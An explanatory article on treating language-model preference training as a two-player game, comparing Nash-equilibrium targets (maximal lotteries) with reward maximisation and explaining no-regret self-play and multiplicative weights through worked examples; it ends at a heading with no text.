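# No-regret learning and self-play for approximating Nash equilibria in language model training

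## What game does preference training set up?

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model, when developers train the model on comparisons instead of text to imitate. Each comparison consists of two replies to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. Most methods turn the verdicts into a score for each reply and train the model to produce high-scoring ones. A smaller group of methods uses the comparisons directly and treats training as a two-player game in which each player submits a reply and the better reply wins. The goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. The standard way to approach this equilibrium is self-play, in which the model competes against itself or its earlier versions and updates by a *no-regret* rule. Over many rounds, the average result of such a rule comes close to that of the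 best fixed choice in hindsight.

### Policies, judges and comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over replies y, written π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Training changes the policy by moving probability from some replies to others.

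*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of preference data. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply is a draft apology with a new deadline, and the other is a suggestion to say you were busy and professors have to deal with it. A labeller picks the apology, and the prompt goes into the training set with the apology as the winner and the other reply as the loser.

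The judge doesn't have to be a person. For the open model OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged and another 125,000 for which the developers skipped judging. In the second set, they took a large model's reply as the winner and a much smaller model's reply as the loser.

Any judge can be described by a *preference function* P(y ≻ y′), the probability that the judge prefers reply y to reply y′ for the same prompt. It is a probability because people disagree, and the same person sometimes makes different choices. The judge must pick one of the two replies, so P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, and a reply compared with an identical copy of itself scores one half.

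### The usual route: turn comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from an assumption about the judge. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 formula that works much like chess ratings, every reply has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and only the gap between two rewards matters:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to output these scores, choosing its parameters so that the recorded verdicts come out as probable as possible. Then they train the policy to earn high reward without straying far from the *reference model* μ it started as:

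maximise E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ), with y drawn from π.

The second term is a penalty with weight τ. The *KL divergence*, KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), measures how far π has moved from μ. It is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability under π and its probability under μ. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if π ever gives a reply that μ never would. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on replies like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

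The same paper introduced the shortcut in its title, DPO for short. The penalised problem has an exact solution on paper: take each reply's probability under μ, multiply it by exp(r(y)/τ), and divide by a constant Z so that everything sums to one. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible reply. But turn the formula round to express the reward through the policy, and it reads

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z.

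Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so Z cancels and the policy can stand in for the reward model. For each recorded pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l, DPO minimises

−log σ( τ log[π(y_w)/μ(y_w)] − τ log[π(y_l)/μ(y_l)] ).

Each DPO step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In its basic form, DPO is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, and it doesn't require a reward model or generating replies during training. This convenience has kept it in use. Both *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning.

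DPO isn't quite equivalent to the method it replaces, though. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three replies. The reference model never produces the third, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first reply beat the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second reply has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two, so a DPO-trained policy can end up favouring the third reply, which no judge saw. An explicit KL penalty prevents this, because the penalty would be infinite if the policy gave the third reply any probability.

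RLHF and DPO both make the strong assumption that a single score per reply explains every preference judgment. If reply b usually beats reply a, and reply c usually beats b, then the Bradley-Terry model implies that c beats a even more often than b beats a or c beats b. Real judges' preferences may not follow this pattern.

### The game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the score and worked with the preference function directly. Two players each choose a policy, π and π′. Each draws a reply to the same prompt, and the payoffs are P(y ≻ y′) for the first player and P(y′ ≻ y) for the second. On average over the draws, the first player receives the *win rate* of π over π′:

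P(π ≻ π′) = Σ Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summing over all y and y′.

The second player receives one minus that, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their positions swaps their payoffs. In training, the two players are typically copies or closely related versions of the same model. The full game averages over prompts, but a policy that can choose its distribution separately for each prompt can treat each one as a separate game, so the notation omits the prompt from here on.

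A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player would gain by switching alone. This game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and that policy has at least an even chance of winning against any other.

Suppose the first player has to announce a policy and the opponent then picks the policy that does best against it. The most that the first player can secure is v = max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′). If the opponent has to announce first instead, the first player should get at least v, because moving second can't hurt. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the first player gets exactly v, provided that the options are finite in number, as replies of limited length are, and the players may randomise. But the game is symmetric, so an opponent who announces first also secures v, which leaves 1 − v for the first player. Therefore v = 1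 − v, and v is one half.

So some policy π* satisfies P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π. If both players use π*, each wins with probability exactly 1/2, and neither can do better by switching, because no policy beats π* with probability above 1/2. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou et al., 2024) calls this guarantee *robust alignment* and considers only policies whose replies the starting model could produce.

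The guarantee holds on average, so π* may lose badly on a particular draw, and it may only tie with a given rival. If one reply beats all the others, π* always gives that reply. This happens with a Bradley-Terry judge when one reply has the highest reward, so without a penalty the game and reward maximisation give the same policy in that case. When no reply beats all the others, π* has to randomise.

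### Where the idea came from

The solution predates chat models. In the *dueling bandits* problem, which Yue and colleagues posed in 2009, a learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two rankings of search results, and observes only which one wins. The original version assumed that the options have a fixed order from best to worst, according to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

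In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped the assumption that the options are ordered. Without an order, there may be no option that beats all the others, so they looked for a randomised choice that beats or ties every option. They named it the *von Neumann winner* and used symmetry and the minimax theorem to show that one always exists. They also criticised simpler rules, such as picking whichever option wins the most pairwise comparisons, because adding identical copies of an option can change the result, which doesn't happen with the von Neumann winner.

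Voting theorists studied the von Neumann winner even earlier. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the *minimax winner* and trace it back to work from 1965. Rafailov and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier work but use Bradley-Terry. Munos and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in December 2023, made it the target for fine-tuning a language model and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy and colleagues followed a month later with the same game, scored from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doesn't change the equilibria.

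### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A policy's *exploitability* is the highest win rate that any opponent can reach against it, minus one half. It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other policy. An opponent's win rate is a weighted average of the win rates of its individual replies, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so some opponent that always gives the same reply does at least as well as any other. In a small game, checking each reply in turn is therefore enough to find the best opponent. A real language model has too many possible replies to list, so experimenters can only test against the opponents they can build.

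Many papers report the *duality gap* instead. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) defines it as the highest win rate any opponent achieves against π, minus π's lowest win rate against any opponent. If the first is m, the second is 1 − m, so the gap is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1, which is twice the exploitability.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Liu and colleagues test their algorithms on a game with three replies, a, b and c. The judge prefers b to a with probability 0.9, c to b with probability 0.9, and a to c with probability 0.8. The preferences run in a circle, so no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce them. Each row gives the chance that the reply on the left wins:

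| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **b** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **c** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A policy that always gives the same reply is easy to exploit here. Always answering a loses to b 90% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.4. Always answering b also has an exploitability of 0.4, and always answering c has 0.3.

Mixing only two of the replies fails as well, since the stronger of the two scores more than half against the mixture. An equilibrium policy must therefore give positive probability to all three. Call the probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. No reply may score above one half against the policy, or an opponent could exploit it. Yet the policy scores exactly one half against itself, and that score is the average of the three replies' scores, weighted by their probabilities. If none is above one half and the average is one half,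 then all three equal one half. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry in the table turns this into three equations:

- for a: −0.4 p_b + 0.3 p_c = 0
- for b: 0.4 p_a − 0.4 p_c = 0
- for c: −0.3 p_a + 0.4 p_b = 0

The equation for b gives p_a = p_c, and the equation for a gives p_c = (4/3) p_b. The probabilities stand in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4, and since they sum to one the equilibrium policy is π* = (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). It is the only one. Checking against the table:

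- a scores (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 11 = 5.5/11 = 1/2
- b scores (0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4) / 11 = 5.5/11 = 1/2
- c scores (0.2 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) / 11 = 5.5/11 = 1/2

Each reply's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Reply b gets the least weight because a's margin over c is slightly smaller than the other two margins.

Liu and colleagues start every algorithm from the policy π = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which gives b the most weight. Against π, a scores 0.39, b scores 0.46, and c scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.64. The best opponent always answers c and wins 64% of the comparisons, so π has an exploitability of 0.14 and a duality gap of 0.28. π is not far from the equilibrium π* in KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(π* ‖ π) is about 0.122, and KL(π ‖ π*) is about 0.126.

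Shifting some probability toward c, the reply that is winning, makes the policy less exploitable, but shifting all of it goes too far. A policy that always answers c loses to reply a 80% of the time, which gives it an exploitability of 0.3, more than double that of the starting policy.

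## Why aim for an equilibrium instead of the highest reward?

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium and the reward maximiser are the same policy whenever a Bradley-Terry model describes the judge exactly and one reply has the highest reward. They also match when there are only two replies, because the one that wins more often gets the higher fitted reward. The two policies can differ only when there are at least three replies and no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce the judge's verdicts. Developers can still fit a reward model to such a judge, so the case for the equilibrium depends on what those rewards measure.

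### What a fitted reward measures

It turns out to be a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A reply's *Borda score*, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average win rate against replies from the same source as the training data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a reward model with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every reply ranks the replies in exactly the order of their Borda scores. At the minimum of the training loss, a small change in r(y) can't lower the loss any further. Setting that derivative to zero gives

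Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)), with z drawn from the training replies.

So the fitted model matches each reply's average win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Some developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, and the rewards then follow the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many rivals a reply beats.

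The Borda score depends on which replies happened to be in the training data, so a reward maximiser can give different replies even when the judge stays the same. In the circular game with replies a, b and c, whose equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), c has the highest score, 0.53, if the training data contain the three replies equally often. If 60% of the data are c and the rest is split evenly between a and b, a scores highest, at 0.60. If 60% are a and the rest is again split evenly, b scores highest, at 0.66.

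Munos and colleagues count this dependence among their main objections to reward models. A preference function takes both replies as inputs, so its correct value for one pair doesn't depend on what else is in the data. (A network that learns the function will still be less accurate on replies unlike those it saw.)

### A small shift in the population

Munos and colleagues also give an example in which three types of people judge three replies. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On every other pair they toss a coin. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. Averaging over the types gives

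- P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2
- P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4
- P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4

These preferences run in a circle, so each reply's weight at equilibrium is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 1/6 − ε/2, 1/6 + ε/4 and 1/6 + ε/4, which add up to 1/2. Dividing by that sum gives the equilibrium policy

π* = (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

Suppose the reward maximiser's training data contain all three replies equally often. Then y₁ has the highest Borda score when ε is positive, and y₂ has the highest when ε is negative. If ε moves from −0.02 to 0.02, the reward maximiser switches from always answering y₂ to always answering y₁, while the equilibrium moves from about (0.323, 0.323, 0.353) to (0.343, 0.343, 0.313). Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who is in the population and better reflects the diversity of their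 preferences.

The first conclusion depends on the example. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two replies, with a share 1/2 + ε of people preferring the first. When ε changes sign, the equilibrium jumps too, from always giving one reply to always giving the other. With three replies whose majority preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium moves smoothly only while none of those preferences reverses. If one does, some reply beats both others, and the equilibrium always gives that reply.

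The second conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the equilibrium spreads its probability over all three replies but not in proportion to how many people favour each one. When ε is positive, type 3 makes up more than a third of the population, yet its favoured reply, y₃, gets less than a third of the probability. Type 1's share of the population falls, while the probability of the reply it favours rises.

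### Can reward-based training reach the equilibrium anyway?

Swamy and colleagues prove that maximising a reward can't, in general, produce the equilibrium policy. They construct a judge over three replies whose only equilibrium policy has the form (x, x, 1 − 2x), with x between 1/3 and 1/2. Training starts from a uniform reference model. If one reply has the highest reward, the reward-maximising policy always gives that reply. If two replies tie for the highest reward, an even split gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), and a three-way tie leaves the policy uniform. None of these policies is the equilibrium. The example of Munos and colleagues has this form for ε between 0 and 1/3.

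This argument leaves out the KL penalty, which spreads the reward maximiser's probability across replies. In the three-types example, the penalised policy still differs from the equilibrium. With ε positive and evenly mixed data, the rewards rank y₁ first, y₃ second and y₂ last. If the reference model is uniform, the penalised policy ranks their probabilities in the same order, whatever the penalty weight. The equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability and y₃ less.

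If developers keep retraining a reward model on the policy's latest replies, its scores change as the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training might reach the equilibrium on average, and they tested it in a simulation. They created three groups, each with a consistent ranking of three options, and mixed them in various proportions so that the combined preferences formed a cycle. Across these mixtures, a learner trained by self-play came very close to the equilibrium, while the learner with a continually updated reward model typically ended up choosing a single option.

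### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, calls the equilibrium policy a *maximal lottery*. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over the options, and it is maximal if its expected majority margin against any other lottery is at least zero. The majority margin of y over y′ is P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y), or 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, so an expected margin of at least zero is equivalent to a win rate of at least one half. Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984, building on 1965 work by Germain Kreweras.

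So choosing between the two targets means choosing between two voting rules, the Borda rule and maximal lotteries, and results about the rules carry over. If two populations have the same maximal lottery, the combined population has it too, which is reassuring for developers who pool preference datasets. The protection against identical copies, which Dudík and colleagues valued, is more fragile, because Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the lottery however similar they are. For example, a paraphrase that beats everything else and wins 50.1% of comparisons against the original takes all of the original's probability. This particular change is harmless if the two replies mean the same thing.

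A reply that beats every other reply is a *Condorcet winner*, and a method that always selects it when it exists is *Condorcet consistent*. Choosing the equilibrium is Condorcet consistent, because a policy that ever gives a different reply loses more than half the time to an opponent that always gives the Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where maximising reward fails to select the Condorcet winner. Of five labellers, two rank the replies y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, and three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Reply y₃ beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the equilibrium always gives it. Against the other two replies, y₁ has an average win rate of 0.7 and y₃ only 0.6, so the reward maximiser always gives y₁.

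The reward maximiser isn't obviously wrong here. Every labeller ranks y₁ first or second, while two of the five put y₃ last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options, and its critics complain that it rewards bland compromises. Someone who prefers compromises to narrow majorities could reasonably prefer y₁. The preferences contain no cycle, so the disagreement is about how best to summarise five opinions.

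When no reply beats all the others and no two replies tie, the equilibrium π* has to mix at least three replies. It draws them only from the *top cycle*, or Smith set, which is the smallest set of replies whose members all beat everything outside it. This property is called *Smith consistency*. To see why it holds, suppose π* gave some probability to replies outside the set. An opponent could copy π*, leave those replies out, and scale up the rest. Against this opponent, the part of π* inside the set would score exactly one half and the part outside would score less, so π* would lose overall. (If π* gave the set no probability, any reply from the set would beat it.)

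The equilibrium may include only part of the top cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues describe four replies in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. The only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probability 1/3 each and y₄ probability 0. Cycles among replies below the top cycle don't affect the equilibrium. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle but y₄ beats all three, the equilibrium puts all its probability on y₄, even though no reward model can match every majority verdict.

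These guarantees don't depend much on the exact payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ and ask which functions keep the guarantees. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the game is Smith consistent exactly when both of these hold:

- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below one half

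The log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), satisfy both. With a Bradley-Terry judge, the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y′), so the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. A preference network can break the first condition if its outputs are inconsistent when the two replies swap places, and this can shift the equilibrium toward replies outside the top cycle. Shi and colleagues note that several networks in use don't guarantee consistent outputs.

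### Do people's preferences really cycle?

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each user's own ranking is consistent, which is known as the *Condorcet paradox*. Suppose a third of users rank short replies first, friendly ones second and thorough ones last. Another third rank friendly first, thorough second and short last, and the remaining third rank thorough first, short second and friendly last. Then two thirds of users prefer short to friendly, two thirds prefer friendly to thorough, and two thirds prefer thorough to short.

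Liu, Long and colleagues ask how often this should happen. For three replies, they simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of them. For longer lists, they assume that each of m labellers independently draws a strict ranking of n replies. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely. In the more general one, the *Luce model*, each reply has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining replies with probability proportional to its weight. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds and there are at least three labellers,

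P(some cycle exists) ≥ 1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂ that don't depend on n. They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. That is 1/√n for three labellers and close to 1/n for a large panel. They conclude that reward models almost certainly can't represent human preferences over many replies.

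The theorem is correct, but it shows only that small panels produce cyclic majorities. It gives no reason to expect cycles in the preference function of a large population, which is what the game is supposed to use. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person ranks y above y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = log λ, so the population as a whole has no cycles. The cycles appear because a fixed panel of labellers judges an ever longer list of replies, many of them nearly tied. If the list is fixed and the weights differ, the cycles disappear as the panel grows, because the majority verdicts settle into the order of the weights.

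The question is therefore empirical, but the evidence these papers cite comes from choices other than those between model replies. For individuals, Munos and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive preferences. For groups, Swamy and colleagues cite a 1954 paper by Kenneth May, and Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cycles in real-world data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, but its voters are evaluation metrics such as accuracy and running time, not people. Language models' own choices can also cycle, possibly because they mix several consistent orderings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests. None of this evidence shows how often people's preferences between model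 replies form a cycle, or how often the cycle is among the top replies, where it would change the equilibrium.

The strength of a cycle is also limited when each person's choices follow a consistent ranking. Any single ranking matches at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the three winning probabilities can add up to at most 2. With the three types of Munos and colleagues, the sum is exactly 2 when ε is zero. In the game with replies a, b and c, it is 2.6. That game works well for testing algorithms, but its cycle is stronger than any mixture of people with consistent rankings could produce.

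### Minorities and proportions

If cycles are rare, most prompts have a Condorcet winner, and for those prompts the equilibrium gives that reply every time, even if 49% of people prefer another. Kim and colleagues argue that a policy should reflect how many people favour each reply. They require each reply's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The 51–49 case shows that maximal lotteries fail this test however small the fraction. The Borda rule fails it too.

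A reply can also lose probability in the equilibrium because people come to like it more. This violates *monotonicity*, which Kim and colleagues list as a property that maximal lotteries lack, whereas the Borda rule satisfies it. In the game with a, b and c, if a's win rate against c rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, all three margins become equal and the equilibrium becomes uniform. The probability of a falls from 4/11 to 1/3, while the probability of b, which beats a, rises.

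*Random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite reply, is perfectly proportional. But pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. If half the population ranks three replies a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair is an even split. The same is true if all six rankings are equally common. Yet b is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second. No method that uses only the preference function, including the equilibrium and the reward maximiser, can distinguish the two populations.

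Changing the payoffs doesn't solve the problem either. For a Bradley-Terry population, one natural target is the *preference-matching* policy, which gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If 51% of people prefer one of two replies, this policy gives that reply 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues ask whether some choice of payoffs makes such a policy the game's only equilibrium. They assume that every reply gets the same constant payoff against itself, that any other payoff is a smooth function of the ratio between the two replies' target probabilities, and that neither the constant nor the function depends on the number of replies. They prove that no payoffs of this kind work for every target.

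The restrictions matter because payoffs that depend on the number of replies can reproduce the target. That number is enormous and unknown for a language model, so such payoffs have little practical use. However, a slightly modified reward objective can match preferences, so a reward-based method has the advantage on this criterion.

### How much welfare can the equilibrium lose?

Some people may have stronger preferences than others, but a comparison records only which reply someone chose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost because this information is missing. In their model, each user gets a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 from each reply y and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger s means that choices follow utilities more reliably. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average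 utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

The bound for the equilibrium has a short proof. Let f(d) = 2σ(sd) − 1 be the margin by which a user prefers a reply worth d more. The curve f bends downward between 0 and 1, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope s/2, and above the straight line from zero to f(1). It follows that for any two utilities u and v,

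f(u − v) ≤ (s/2)u − f(1)v.

Now let u be a user's utility from the equilibrium's reply and v the utility from the welfare-maximising policy's reply. Averaged over users and replies, the left side is the equilibrium's margin over that policy, which can't be negative. So (s/2) times the equilibrium's average utility is at least f(1) times the best possible average. The distortion is therefore at most

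s / (2f(1)) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

At s = 1 this bound is 1.08. At s = 5 it is 2.53, so the equilibrium is guaranteed only about 39% of the best average utility. For large s the bound grows like s/2. Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee lower distortion when each user supplies a single comparison. The reward maximiser's distortion is at least about s for large s, roughly twice the equilibrium's bound. It can grow exponentially in s when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

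This is the strongest argument for the equilibrium, because it doesn't rely on cycles. But it is a worst-case guarantee, and the equilibrium can still give users a lower average utility than another policy would. Take s = 20, and suppose that 60% of users get a utility of 0.3 from reply y and 0 from y′, while the other 40% get 1 from y′ and 0 from y. Reply y wins about 60% of comparisons, so the equilibrium and the reward maximiser both always give y. The average utility is then 0.18, whereas always giving y′ would achieve 0.40.

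The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a chat service with user accounts has some information about each user and can serve different groups differently. Their method learns one policy that uses group membership and matches the best possible bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.28 under the equilibrium and 1.08 under their method.

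## How does playing against itself bring a policy toward the equilibrium?

Three linear equations gave the equilibrium of the game with replies a, b and c, but that method needs the whole table of payoffs. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) point out that a player may not know the table, or that it may be too large for linear programming, the standard way to solve such games. Both problems arise with a language model, because it has too many possible replies to list and each comparison reveals only one of the judge's preferences. They instead propose playing the game repeatedly and learning from the results.

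### Regret

Suppose a learner plays T rounds. In round t the learner chooses a policy π_t, an opponent chooses a policy ν_t, and the learner receives the win rate P(π_t ≻ ν_t). Once the rounds are over, we can work out how many wins each single reply would have earned against the same opponents. The learner's *regret* is the gap between the best of these totals and the learner's own:

Regret(T) = max over y of Σ P(y ≻ ν_t) − Σ P(π_t ≻ ν_t), summing over rounds t = 1 to T.

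As with exploitability, comparing with mixtures of replies as well would change nothing.

For example, suppose the opponent in the three-reply game answers b in 60 rounds and c in 40. Always answering a would have won 0.1 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 38 rounds on average. Always answering b would have won 34, and always answering c would have won 74. A learner that won 60 rounds therefore has a regret of 74 − 60 = 14.

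A rule for choosing policies is *no-regret* if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do. Freund and Schapire even let the opponent see π_t before choosing ν_t. A no-regret learner therefore has to randomise, because its regret could grow in proportion to T if it committed to a single reply in each round. In the three-reply game, the opponent could meet a with b, b with c, and c with a, which would keep the learner's win rate at or below 0.2. The average of the opponent's policies scores one half against itself, so at least one fixed reply would, in hindsight, have scored one half or more against it. The regret would then grow by at least 0.3 per round.

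### From low regret to a policy that is hard to beat

In self-play the opponent in round t is the learner's own current version, so ν_t = π_t. A policy ties with itself, so the learner earns exactly one half in every round. Meanwhile, a reply's average win rate against the T versions is the same as its win rate against the *average policy*

π̄_T = (π_1 + … + π_T) / T,

which picks one of the versions at random and uses it to write the whole reply. Dividing the regret by T then gives

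Regret(T)/T = max over y of P(y ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2.

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average policy. So if a policy plays against itself and updates by any no-regret rule, the exploitability of its average policy goes to zero.

Swamy and colleagues proved this for preference games in general, bounding the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, by 2 Regret(T)/T. Their proof starts from the traditional setup, known as *dueling*, in which two learners train against each other. If both learners use a no-regret rule, the averages of their policies approach an equilibrium. If they also start from the same policy and use the same rule, then in a symmetric game they see identical win rates and make identical updates in the first round, and therefore in every later round. (If the rule involves chance, both learners can use the same random numbers.) The second learner is a copy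 of the first, so there is no need to train it. This saves the memory of a second model and avoids adversarial training, which Swamy and colleagues describe as notoriously unstable.

This argument only works if the game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and payoffs. Otherwise, the learner couldn't stand in for its opponent, and developers would have to train two models.

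### The multiplicative weights update

All that is missing is a no-regret rule. *Multiplicative weights* multiplies each reply's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current version:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

The step size η is positive, and the normaliser Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) makes the new probabilities sum to one. Freund and Schapire adapted the rule from Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's algorithm for combining predictions, and describe it as essentially equivalent to their own earlier *Hedge* algorithm. Rules with similar guarantees go back to work by James Hannan and David Blackwell in the 1950s.

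Here is one step with η = 1 in the three-reply game, from the starting policy π_1 = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) that Liu and colleagues use:

| | Probability | Win rate | Probability × exp(win rate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.295 | 0.178 |
| **b** | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.792 | 0.478 |
| **c** | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.569 | 0.343 |

The third column of numbers sums to Z_1 = 1.656, and dividing each entry by Z_1 gives the last column. Reply c gains probability because it beats the current policy, while a and b lose some. The best opponent still always answers c, and it now wins 63.8% of the time instead of 64%. Exploitability has fallen only from 0.140 to 0.138.

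A much larger step overshoots. With η = 20, c would get about 95% of the probability, and reply a would then win 77% of the time.

### The same update as mirror descent

*Mirror descent* is a family of optimisation methods that includes ordinary gradient ascent (or descent, when the aim is to minimise). Each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a charge for moving away from the current point. In self-play, the objective is the win rate against π_t. It is already linear in π, so it needs no approximation. If the charge is the KL divergence divided by the step size, the next policy is the one that maximises

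P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

To solve this, rearrange the multiplicative weights formula to express π_t through π_{t+1}, and substitute it into the KL term. The win rates cancel, which leaves

(1/η) log Z_t − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}).

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π = π_{t+1} and negative for every other policy, so the multiplicative weights update is the exact solution.

The penalty in mirror descent is the gap between a convex function, called the regulariser, and its tangent at the current point. Here the regulariser is the negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y), which makes the penalty the KL divergence. If the regulariser is half the sum of squares instead, the penalty is half the squared distance, and the step becomes ordinary gradient ascent followed by a projection back onto the set of probability distributions. From (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, this method moves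 to about (0.093, 0.463, 0.443). A gradient step adds the same amount to the probabilities of two replies with equal win rates, even if the model often writes one and almost never writes the other. Multiplicative weights changes probabilities in proportion to their current size, which is more sensible when most possible replies are gibberish.

This maximisation has the same form as the one in RLHF, with the win rate against the current version as the reward, the current version as the reference model, and 1/η as the penalty weight. The reward in RLHF stays fixed while the policy trains, but in self-play it changes every round because a reply that beat the last version may lose to the next one.

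### Proof that the average policy approaches the equilibrium

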